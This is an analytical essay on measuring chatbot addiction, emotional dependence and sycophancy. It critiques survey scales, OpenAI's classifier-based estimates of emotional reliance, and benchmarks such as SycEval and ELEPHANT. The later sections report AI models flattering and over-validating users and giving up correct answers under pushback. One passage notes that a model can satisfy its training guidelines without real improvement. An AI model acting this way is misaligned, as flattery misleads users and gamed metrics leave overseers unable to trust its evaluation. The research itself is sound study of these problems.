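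$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{df_M\,(N-1)}} \qquad \text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{\chi^2_B - df_B}$$

The chi-square of 2,320 with 55 degrees of freedom in the paper's abstract comes from Bartlett's test, a preliminary check that the answers are related at all. It therefore belongs to the baseline, although the abstract presents it as a result for the one-factor model. Calculated from the RMSEA of 0.178, the one-factor model's chi-square should be about 462. That exceeds its degrees of freedom by 418, compared with an excess of 2,265 for the baseline. One factor therefore removes about 82 per cent of the mismatch, which is consistent with the reported CFI.

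These cut-offs are conventions, and a scale that narrowly missed one might still be useful. This scale misses all four, and its RMSEA is more than twice the limit. Tiring and İslamoğlu also used the same 301 people for both analyses, which normally makes the fit look better because the model is tested on the data that suggested it. They describe the fit as "weak to moderate" but conclude that the scale is valid and reliable.

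The correlations suggest why alpha was high anyway. The mean correlation is 0.55 among the first four statements and 0.72 among the next six, but only 0.39 between the two groups. The scale may measure two related things, as in a milder version of Cortina's twelve-question example. Tiring and İslamoğlu suggest that later researchers try a two-factor model.

The only outside check was a correlation of 0.52 with another questionnaire, the Artificial Intelligence Dependence Scale. According to Dagnino and colleagues, that scale's components include a need to keep up one's image and a fear of becoming obsolete, which sound more like anxiety about work than addiction. Tiring and İslamoğlu took the correlation as evidence that the two scales measure similar things, and the gap between them as evidence of discriminant validity. They did not compare the scores with depression, loneliness or enthusiasm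 for ChatGPT.

Other researchers have avoided the statistical faults. Chen and colleagues reported a CFI of 0.92 and an RMSEA of 0.07, two measures of fit, in their second group of students. In *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,508 people in China and the United States, reduced 31 statements to nine, and confirmed the shorter scale's structure with another 1,426 people. The structure held for both countries and for men and women. But good fit shows only that the answers have the predicted pattern, not that a high scorer is ill or even unhappy.

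### Addicted to friends

In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) showed how far the usual procedure can go wrong. They took statements from widely cited social media addiction scales, reworded them to be about spending time with friends in person, and validated the result as makers of social media scales do. In a sample of 807 people, factor analysis found three factors, and the scores were fairly stable when people answered again four weeks later. Under the usual scoring rules, 69 per cent of the sample would be classified as addicted to their friends.

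The study was a satire that used real statistics. People who think about their friends a lot, feel better in their company and miss them when apart will agree with most of the statements, and their answers will be consistent. The procedure doesn't distinguish addiction from an ordinary liking for company. To test discriminant validity, a researcher would have to check whether high scorers differ from people who are merely sociable, for example by losing their jobs because of their friendships.

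The joke does not prove that social media addiction is imaginary. Someone could reword an alcohol questionnaire to be about tea and find many tea addicts, and alcoholism would still be real. Other evidence, such as liver disease and lost jobs, distinguishes alcoholism from tea drinking, and the social media and chatbot scales mostly lack such evidence. According to The Psychologist, Satchell and colleagues urged researchers to test which parts of social media use differ from seeking company offline.

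For chatbots, the comparison group would be people who use them heavily and are happy to. As evidence that their scale was valid, Chen and colleagues reported that high scorers used chatbots more often and for longer, but a scale that measured enthusiasm would give the same result. They also found that high scorers were lonelier and scored higher on the Bergen scale. The link with loneliness is more useful evidence, although lonely people might just have more reason to talk to a chatbot. The link with the Bergen scale is weak evidence, because the researchers borrowed from that scale to make theirs.

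### The dispute over "ChatGPT addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) rejected the label "addiction" for chatbot use in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*. They counted at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on criteria for substance use disorders, and considered them part of a long history of moral panics about new technology. In their view, calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment. They found no such evidence for chatbots, and warned that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

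Billieux had applied much the same standard when he supported the diagnosis of gaming disorder. The standard is sensible, but evidence that fell short of it in early 2025 does not show that chatbots cannot be addictive. ChatGPT was little more than two years old, and few researchers had looked for impairment. Bursa, a Romanian newspaper, nevertheless claimed in its headline about the article that AI chatbots "are not addictive", which goes well beyond the evidence.

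The case that chatbots can be addictive is mostly about their features. *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?* (Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali, 2025) argued that several features of ChatGPT could make people dependent on it. It responds seriously to every question, recalls earlier conversations and helps with almost any task, so users may feel understood and competent and lose track of time. It also offers companionship that requires almost nothing in return. Because it tends to answer questions on the user's own terms, it may confirm what the user already believes, and the user may return for more confirmation.

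This is a plausible account of how dependence might develop, but much of it also describes a good reference book or a patient colleague. Yankouskaya and colleagues conceded that evidence was lacking and said they used "addiction" to mean a tendency towards dependence, not a formal diagnosis. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since one denies that researchers have shown chatbot use to meet the criteria for an addiction and the other argues that it might become something similar.

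Some clinicians think compulsive chatbot use already occurs. *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), a commentary that compares AI companies to drug cartels, says that some users, especially young or vulnerable ones, become so dependent that they lose human relationships. But the commentary also says it is "far too early" to add chatbot addiction to the diagnostic manuals, and it advises clinicians to ask patients with new or worsening symptoms about chatbots. Clinicians can do this without deciding whether the addiction exists.

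Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all modelled on a celebrity he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and to avoid the subject of love, and he improved over the next ten days. This is the kind of impairment that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues wanted evidence of, though in only one patient. His depression might explain part of it, and so might his infatuation, which the chatbot could have intensified without causing.

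Withdrawal is especially hard to interpret. When OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that some users disliked, the Psychiatric Times commentary explained their anger as withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a 2026 paper on mental health apps, points out that distress may be an expected response when a company suddenly removes or degrades a support service, and that this may be a consumer protection issue. An addict, a grieving user and someone with a deadline would all agree with a statement such as "I feel upset when I can't use it."

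### A scale that starts from a different theory

After writing *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, Yankouskaya and two co-authors worked with other colleagues on LLM-D12, a scale that mostly leaves out the symptoms of addiction. They wrote 26 statements about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, covering personal relevance, one-sided social bonds, productivity and reliance on the model for decisions. They recruited British adults online and analysed answers from 526 of them, using half of the sample to find the factors underlying the answers and the other half to test those factors.

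Twelve statements remained, in two groups of six. "Instrumental dependency" includes feeling less confident about decisions without the chatbot. "Relationship dependency" includes treating the chatbot as a genuine companion and feeling less need to talk to other people. The two-factor model fitted reasonably well, with a CFI of 0.958 and an RMSEA of 0.076. Alpha was 0.84 for the instrumental group and 0.91 for the relationship group.

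The evidence that the two forms of dependency are separate is mixed. A single-factor model fitted much worse, which supports separating them. Another test requires each factor to explain more of the variation in its own statements than it shares with the other factor. Instrumental dependency barely passed, explaining 0.504 and sharing 0.503. The two forms are clearly related, and a slightly different sample could have reversed that result.

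Yankouskaya and colleagues argue that dependence on chatbots differs from internet addiction, partly because statements resembling symptoms of internet addiction, such as losing control of one's time, performed badly and were dropped. But all seven statements that failed the first quality check were reverse-scored, meaning that agreement counted against dependency. The one about time, for example, had people rate whether they spend exactly the time they need and no more. People often answer reverse-scored statements inconsistently, so a simpler explanation for some of the failures may be the wording of the statements rather than the symptoms they describe.

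The scale's correlations with other measures also make it harder to use as evidence of harm. A favourable attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of both kinds of dependency, ahead of trust in the chatbot and internet addiction. This makes sense if people depend on tools they like, but it means enthusiasts will tend to score high. The researchers did not compare the scores with depression or loneliness, and none of the scale's statements covers whether the chatbot has harmed the person's work, sleep or health. Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge this and say that dependency in their sense need not mean anything is wrong.

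### Three problems under similar names

Dagnino and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, most of them surveys at a single point in time. Seventeen came from China, and 20 used university students. The studies called their subject addiction, dependence, overreliance or compulsive use, often without distinguishing between these, and eight gave no definition. The reviewers sorted the rest into three strands:

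- **Compulsive use**: a person can't control how much they use the AI. It tends to go with depression, loneliness and social anxiety.
- **Cognitive reliance**: a person hands over thinking they would otherwise do. In one experiment, students who had worked with AI did worse at problem-solving and coding once they lost access to it.
- **Emotional dependence**: a person forms a bond with the AI. It tends to go with loneliness, anxious attachment and a belief that the AI is warm or understanding.

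A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT may feel no affection for it, and someone who loves a chatbot may still think well without it. One person could have two or all of these problems, but evidence of one isn't evidence of another.

The reviewers also compared each study's definition of the problem with the statements used to measure it. Of six studies that defined the problem as emotional dependence, four used statements about addictive behaviour, and only one clearly measured an emotional bond. Another scale combined statements about losing control of ChatGPT use, regarding ChatGPT as an intimate friend, and always preferring it for finding information. The last could simply mean that ChatGPT is useful. Dagnino and colleagues compare such reliance to using a calculator, and argue that it becomes a problem only when it brings impairment, loss of control or distress.

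This mismatch matters more in a lawsuit than in a journal. A lawyer whose client had withdrawn from her family could cite a study of "AI dependence" that found only that students under pressure like help with their coursework. The company's expert could show that the study doesn't support the claim just by reading the questionnaire's statements aloud.

As with gaming, the published rates depend partly on the questionnaire. Vasiliu reports that 17 per cent of a group of Chinese adolescents counted as dependent on AI, rising to 24 per cent a semester later. Vasiliu also reports that 33 per cent of 248 students in Zimbabwe showed addictive patterns.

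### What a score could prove about a product

Even a better scale would be a poor way to show that a particular person is ill. Nobody knows the real figures for chatbots, but suppose that 2 per cent of users have a serious problem, and that a questionnaire correctly flags 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 18 who have the problem and 98 who do not. A plaintiff would therefore need a clinician's assessment, with the score as supporting evidence at most.

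A score is also weak evidence of what caused the problem. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed people more than once but measured problematic use only in the later survey, so it could not show whether problematic use had risen. One of the three statements in its measure is "I suffer from sleep deprivation due to excessive use of AI conversational agents." Anyone who agrees is reporting a symptom and judging its cause. They may be right, but a person who lies awake with anxiety and talks to a chatbot to pass the time could give the same answer.

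The wording is also a problem for a claim against one company. Participants in the same study reported how often they used 13 different platforms, from Microsoft Copilot to Replika, but the statements about problematic use referred to AI conversational agents in general. A high score from someone who uses several platforms can't show which one is responsible. LLM-D12 is better suited to this because people answer about the chatbot they use most.

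Evidence about particular features would be more useful to a plaintiff. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* listed 15 design features and asked users whether each one increased or decreased their use. Users can report what they noticed, but they may not know what keeps them coming back. Another approach is to observe what people choose. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* describes a study of young adults in Bogotá in which, under some conditions, using AI tools was more rewarding than money. This approach doesn't rely on self-reports, but something can be very rewarding without being harmful.

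The scales could be more useful for comparing groups. If a developer randomly gave some users a chatbot with memory and others the same chatbot without it, and the first group later reported more failed attempts to cut down and more lost sleep, that would be good evidence that the feature can cause those problems. A company that ignored such a result would struggle to claim it had no warning. The scale would not have to diagnose anyone correctly, as long as its errors affected both groups equally. But if the scale also measured enthusiasm, the company could reasonably reply that people simply liked the version with memory more.

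## Emotional dependence: how OpenAI defined and counted it

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means relying on it for emotional needs to a degree that harms the user. Most surveys about it question people only once, so they can't show how the chatbot affected them. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of ChatGPT that went beyond one-time surveys. One was a trial that randomly assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT. The other analysed how people were already using it.

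### The trial

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. Each person used either a text-only version, a voice with a neutral manner, or a voice with a more engaging one. The researchers also gave some people personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, gave others practical ones, such as learning to budget, and let the rest talk about anything.

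The trial had four main outcomes: loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers measured emotional dependence with the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale, which psychologists had written for relationships between people. They measured problematic use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, whose Turkish translation later fitted its own model badly. They averaged the answers on each scale into a score from 1 to 5. They first measured both outcomes at the end of week one, so the trial could not detect any change in the first few days.

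Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, detected no significant effect of the assigned version or task. Earlier accounts of the trial were more definite. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint summary from March 2025, linked brief use of the voice modes to better well-being and non-personal conversations to greater dependence. The later wording is safer, because some of these differences appeared when the researchers adjusted for how long people had used the chatbot. People chose how long to talk after being assigned a version, and the version might have influenced that choice, so the adjustment loses some of the protection that randomisation provides.

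The people who chose to use ChatGPT most became more dependent on it and socialised less over the month. The correlation between usage time and change in socialising was −0.217, so the two shared about 5 per cent of their variation. This small correlation may not reflect an effect of the chatbot at all. The researchers adjusted for people's starting scores, which addresses the simplest alternative explanation, that heavy users were already isolated. The adjustment doesn't account for changes in people's lives during the month. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might then have seen fewer friends and talked to ChatGPT more.

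The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but socialising less, and nobody can say whether ChatGPT caused either change. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial, run by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, that did have a comparison group. They assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming.

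These findings do little to help a plaintiff prove general causation, but they are also weak evidence for OpenAI. Both of its studies excluded people who said they were under 18, and most participants did little more than the required five minutes a day. The nine groups averaged 109 people, so if one user in a hundred were susceptible to serious harm, a typical group would have included about one such person, too few to show in the group's average.

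Participants also said, at the start and end of the trial, whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that among those given personal prompts, preference for a human fell by 10.3 per cent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 per cent. Among those who could talk about anything, preference for a human fell by 5.4 per cent and preference for AI rose by 9.5 per cent. Preferences hardly changed among those given practical prompts. Because participants were assigned their tasks at random, these results are better evidence of cause than those for heavy users. But the question was not one of the trial's four main outcomes, and a person can find ChatGPT better to talk to than she expected without being dependent on it. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that stated preferences may not match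 what people do.

### Signs of attachment in ordinary conversations

For the other study, OpenAI ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them. Each classifier instructs a language model to answer a question, such as whether the chatbot has called the user "honey". Five cover broad themes, including loneliness, problematic use and possible dependence. OpenAI defined possible dependence as hints that the user depends on the model for emotional validation or support. Phang and colleagues checked the classifiers against a small set of internal examples and treated the results as a rough description of how people use ChatGPT, not a precise account of any one conversation.

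OpenAI focused on "power users", people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional conversations. Those conversations came largely from the top tenth of the group, and a few people triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations.

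Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 survey responses and could match about 400 of them with enough conversations in English. People who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. The survey question and the classifiers therefore gave convergent evidence of warmth towards the chatbot, but neither could show that anyone's life had got worse.

In an early sample of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. In the trial, where people could not choose between voice and text, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice made users more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose to have it aloud, which would explain the difference. Without the trial, an expert might have mistakenly blamed the voice feature.

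### The October 2025 estimates

Seven months after the joint summary, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who showed signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week and described changes to how ChatGPT responds. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted those shares into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

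| Category | What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | Possible signs of a mental health emergency | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicide | Explicit signs of possible planning or intent; for messages, also implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance | Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

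The three groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together. OpenAI also warned that conversations this rare are hard to detect and that its estimates might change materially.

OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance does not quite match what it counted. Its guidelines separate healthy use from worrying patterns, such as signs of an "exclusive attachment" to ChatGPT that damages the person's relationships, health or responsibilities. But the published figure is for "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", which might not harm the person at all. The mismatch is understandable, since someone who is neglecting her children for ChatGPT may never mention it there. The 1.2 million are therefore people whose messages suggested strong attachment, and an unknown share of them meet the definition.

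Outside researchers define emotional dependence differently. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) uses the term for seeking comfort from the AI itself, which was common in its transcripts of people talking to companion chatbots. Five transcripts (6.9 per cent) included claims that only the AI could meet the person's needs, which are closer to OpenAI's "exclusive attachment", and only two included distress about the attachment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, uses a stricter test than seeking comfort. It counts users who describe a trauma or thank the model warmly as attached only if they also use the language of a relationship or depend emotionally on the model's replies.

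These are different groups of users, and people who seek out a companion chatbot are probably more attached than the average ChatGPT user. Even so, as with gaming, the choice of definition could make the problem look common or very rare.

Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, tested a five-item scale on 5,855 people. They designed it to separate emotional dependence from time spent with a chatbot and from using one for tasks, much as LLM-D12 separates two kinds of dependency. They found strong reliability and a single factor, which supports treating the attachment as one thing, but anyone using the scale would still have to decide how much of it is too much.

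### What the clinicians agreed about

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI by writing ideal answers, rating responses or giving advice. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, they found that the new GPT-5 gave 42 per cent fewer undesired responses than an older model, GPT-4o. When clinicians rated the same response, they agreed on whether it was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

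That agreement was about ChatGPT's replies, so it doesn't show whether clinicians would agree about which users are emotionally reliant, which the 0.15 per cent depends on. Some agreement also happens by chance, which makes the rate less impressive than it sounds. If two clinicians each approved of half the responses at random, they would agree 50 per cent of the time, and an actual rate of 74 per cent would be about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If each approved of 80 per cent at random, they would agree 68 per cent of the time, and 74 per cent would be less than a fifth of the way. OpenAI called the agreement "fair", which seems right.

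OpenAI gave two other measures of its progress on emotional reliance. It estimated that responses falling short of its guidelines in recent real use had dropped by about 80 per cent from the August version of GPT-5. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share that met the guidelines rose from 50 to 97 per cent, so failures fell by 94 per cent.

The clinicians found the smallest improvement even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already reported was worse than the August GPT-5 at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. A comparison with the weaker model should have produced a drop larger than 80 per cent. Either the clinicians reviewed harder conversations or they were stricter than the automated graders. OpenAI uses the same guidelines to train the model and to track its performance, so a model could learn to satisfy them without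 satisfying a psychiatrist to the same degree.

All three figures also measure ChatGPT's replies. Even if those replies improved by 80 per cent, the number of people who depend on ChatGPT might have fallen by much less, or not at all.

### The arithmetic of rare conditions

Suppose that 0.15 per cent of users really are emotionally reliant. Suppose also that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, which means that it flags 90 per cent of them, and a specificity of 99 per cent, which means that it correctly passes over 99 per cent of everyone else. These error rates are only illustrative, because OpenAI did not give any with its estimates. Among a million users, 1,500 are reliant and the classifier flags 1,350 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. The share of flagged users who are true cases is

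$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.0015}{0.90 \times 0.0015 + 0.01 \times 0.9985} \approx 0.12$$

The classifier flags about 1.1 per cent of users, more than seven times the true rate, and only 12 per cent of those flagged are emotionally reliant. OpenAI made the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It added that it must accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

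The calculation also implies a minimum specificity for OpenAI's own classifier. If 0.15 per cent is simply the share of users it flagged, its specificity must be at least 99.85 per cent, because otherwise false alarms alone would exceed that share. The true number of emotionally reliant users would still be uncertain. With a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent, it would be about 0.06 per cent of users, or 445,000 people. With a specificity of 99.99 per cent, it would be about 0.16 per cent, or 1.2 million. At that same specificity, if the classifier caught only half of the real cases, the number would be more than 2 million. OpenAI may have corrected its estimate for such errors, but it did not say so.

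A plaintiff who learned that OpenAI had flagged her conversations would therefore have weak evidence that she was emotionally reliant, but better evidence that the company had some warning, because even a mistaken flag would have alerted it to a possible problem. The total is also evidence of warning. Even the lowest of these estimates is hundreds of thousands of people a week, and OpenAI could hardly claim after October 2025 that it had never considered that users might become emotionally reliant.

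### When the company does the counting

OpenAI wrote the definition, holds the conversations, built the classifier and reported the improvement. It could also be liable for the harm it was measuring. Nothing suggests that it made up its figures, but it had a reason to prefer a narrow definition, and no outsider can repeat the count. OpenAI publicly described its guidelines on emotional reliance in only one sentence. It has reasonably warned that later figures may not be comparable because its tools will change. But if the next estimate is lower, readers won't know whether fewer people are dependent or the definition has changed.

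A company also decides what to leave unpublished. In November 2026 *The New York Times* reported on an internal OpenAI document in which about 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations sought life advice. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nearly half of those were about relationships and other personal problems, and that OpenAI's researchers warned the advice could inflame emotions. Shi and colleagues cite reports on ChatGPT and Claude, a rival chatbot, in which emotional support made up about 3 per cent of interactions. The two figures can both be right, because asking how to answer a date's message differs from seeking comfort. The public learned the larger figure only because an employee shared the document.

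There is a good case for OpenAI doing this work anyway, because nobody else has the data. The percentages in *From Reliance to Overreliance* imply a total of 72 transcripts, far too few to find something that affects one user in 700. Handing millions of private conversations to outside researchers would create a different harm. OpenAI's estimates also gave its critics a number to use against it, and a company that only wanted to protect itself could have published nothing. The states built much of their case against Meta on Meta's own research into problematic use. If every such measurement is used as evidence against the company that made it, company lawyers will advise against measuring.

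An independent check would not have to expose everyone's conversations. OpenAI published the prompts for its 2025 classifiers, so others can at least test them on volunteered conversations. Shi and colleagues want regulators to require independent audits of heavy emotional use, and Meta accepted an independent auditor in its settlement with the states. An auditor could ask clinicians to judge a sample of flagged and unflagged users without knowing which were which, then publish the error rates. The unflagged sample would have to be large, because if the classifier misses a tenth of the real cases, 10,000 unflagged users would include only one or two of the missed cases.

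### Whether attachment has to be harmful

People depend on spouses, friends and therapists, and few would call that an illness. Some evidence suggests that attachment to a chatbot can be benign too. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which is mostly about the dangers, cites a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Feeling heard seemed to explain part of the effect. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes another study, which identified a group of "satisfied dependents" who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use. A count based on questionnaire scores would include them as cases of dependence, though many might say the chatbot had improved their lives.

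*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship with an AI predicted lower well-being, and that less contact with other people accounted for the link. Shi and colleagues worry that a chatbot that is always available and never tires makes friends seem like hard work by comparison. Someone could feel better every evening and still have fewer friends after a year. But the finding does not prove that AI companionship lowers well-being, and for a person who is housebound or has no one to call, the alternative to the chatbot may be no conversation at all.

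OpenAI's definition leaves room for benign attachment because it requires harm to the person's life. Its example of a good response leaves less room, because the user says only that he likes talking to AIs more than to real people, which doesn't show any such harm. ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to the good things people give him, not replace them, which is kind and probably sensible advice.

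Discouraging attachment also has risks. *Irresponsible Counselors* also describes research by Linnea Laestadius and colleagues on Replika, a companion app whose users felt that the chatbot understood them and was always there. When the company abruptly changed the chatbot or cut off the relationship, users reported intense loss and emotional harm. A developer that trains its chatbot to be more distant could hurt the users it is trying to protect, particularly if the change is sudden.

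## Sycophancy: a fault in the model or a judgement about tone?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests support. Unlike addiction and emotional dependence, which are conditions of a person, it is a pattern in the product's replies. A developer can send a model a thousand messages, count the sycophantic replies, and repeat the test on the next version. This avoids the dispute about diagnosing users, but someone still has to decide which replies are sycophantic.

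Experts often disagree about how sycophantic a particular behaviour is. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related subjects. About 94 per cent agreed that it is a significant problem in current AI systems. But when they rated how sycophantic 24 behaviours were, the reliability was only 0.18 for a single expert's ratings, compared with 0.96 for the group's average. These figures are consistent, because the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives 0.96 for 106 raters with a mean correlation of 0.18 between them. Averaging over enough people produces a stable ranking even if any two of them often disagree, but a court is likely to hear from only a few experts.

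### From wrong answers to bad advice

Sycophancy is easiest to measure when a question has a right answer. A tester asks a maths question, tells the model that its correct answer is wrong, and records whether it gives in. *SycEval*, by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, tested how models respond to this kind of pressure. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with models giving in on facts or logic. The experts rated abandoning a correct answer as the most sycophantic of the 24 behaviours.

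Sycophancy is harder to measure in political opinions because there is no answer key. A tester can check whether a model's view of a tax changes with the user's stated politics, but a change is reasonable if the user has made a good argument. Ye and colleagues describe one solution, which is to count only the change beyond what a perfectly rational agent would make after seeing the same evidence, though someone must then decide what that agent would think.

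Sycophancy is harder still to judge in personal conflicts. If a user describes a quarrel with her sister, the model has only her side, and some sympathy may be ordinary kindness. The experts considered unwarranted praise clearly sycophantic, but on average they rated subtler behaviour, such as a deferential tone or leaving out criticism that might hurt, as close to neutral.

A model can do well on one kind of sycophancy test and badly on another. Ye and colleagues point out that SycEval ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model, while ELEPHANT, a test based on personal advice, ranked it as the least. The comparison is imperfect because SycEval tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT tested Gemini 1.5 Flash. But a developer can train a model to stand by correct sums without changing how it talks about break-ups, so a good result on factual questions is weak evidence of how the model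 handles personal advice.

### ELEPHANT's comparison with people

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, started from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that a person wants to maintain in front of others. They defined social sycophancy as preserving the user's face too much, and measured four forms:

- **Validation**: reassuring the user about their feelings or perspective.
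- **Indirectness**: hedging instead of giving clear guidance.
- **Framing**: accepting a doubtful assumption in the user's message.
- **Moral sycophancy**: taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

For the first three, GPT-4o labelled each reply 1 if it showed the behaviour and 0 if it did not. A model's score is the average difference between its labels and those of human replies to the same messages. With *P* for the set of messages and *s* for a label, the formula is

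$$S = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left( s_{\text{model}}(p) - s_{\text{human}}(p) \right)$$

On 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models validated the user in 72 per cent of replies on average, compared with 22 per cent for people. The models were indirect in 84 per cent of replies, compared with 21 per cent for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for people. GPT-4o's labels matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83 per cent of the time.

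The human baseline is the weakest part of this comparison. Strangers who answer questions online are probably blunter than a friend or a counsellor, and a long chatbot reply has more room for a sympathetic sentence. Cheng and colleagues accept that human replies are only a practical baseline, and that validation can be appropriate. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged at fault. The models still scored an average of 46 percentage points higher than the top-voted human comments.

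The test of moral sycophancy needs no human baseline. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had sided with the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each from the other person's point of view. In 48 per cent of conflicts, on average, the models told both people they were not at fault. The rate ranged from 15 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 68 per cent for Llama-3-8B. This test seems to provide the benchmark's best evidence, because a model with unusual moral views could still pass by applying them consistently.

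Measuring moral sycophancy this way depends on accurate retellings of the original posts. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52 per cent of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewritten post leaves out the worst thing someone did, a model may be right to excuse them. Using only the faithful versions reduced the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial.

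A benchmark may also misrepresent what ordinary users see. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) applies ELEPHANT to the chat interface and to the API, which other software uses to access a model, and reports in its title that the results differ. Sycophancy may differ between long conversations and single messages too. Ye and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, Claude's maker, showing that Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where the user pushed back and 9 per cent of those without pushback.

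### What people perceive as sycophantic

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues objected in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers were measuring sycophancy without studying how people perceive it. Researchers have since asked people about this directly in two questionnaires.

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people in three samples read conversations and rate the chatbot. The researchers began with 30 statements and kept eight, which formed three factors: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view without questioning it), obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation). In the second sample, a chatbot instructed to be agreeable and flattering averaged 4.09 out of 5, while one instructed to challenge the user averaged 2.70.

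The scale was consistent, with an alpha of 0.86 in the second sample and 0.83 in the third. The three-factor model fitted the third sample fairly well by most measures, but the RMSEA of 0.11 was too high. The RMSEA fell to 0.08 once the researchers allowed for two statements with similar meanings.

Its content validity is more doubtful. Dictionary definitions of sycophancy emphasise insincerity, but Rehani and colleagues dropped their statements about sincerity because the answers gave erratic results in the statistical analysis. They also considered hedging as a possible part of sycophancy, but kept no statements about it. ELEPHANT treats indirectness as one of four forms of sycophancy, so the two measures differ in what they count as sycophancy.

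People who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to find it more empathetic, with a correlation of 0.32 in the second sample and 0.24 in the third. Rehani and colleagues suggest that the warmth people want from AI may be "precisely what makes it sycophantic". These correlations are too small to support that on their own, since the two ratings share only 6 to 10 per cent of their variation. Obsequiousness had almost no correlation with empathy, so a developer could probably remove the flattery without making a chatbot seem less caring. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment that gives stronger evidence for this link, in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic.

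*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) treats sycophancy as an excess of something useful in moderation. Its five levels are Critical, Neutral, Affirmative, Sycophantic and Hyper-Sycophantic. A Critical reply questions the user's perspective, an Affirmative one supports it to a limited extent, and a Hyper-Sycophantic one glorifies it. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write scenarios about conflicts at work and in private life, with a reply for each level.

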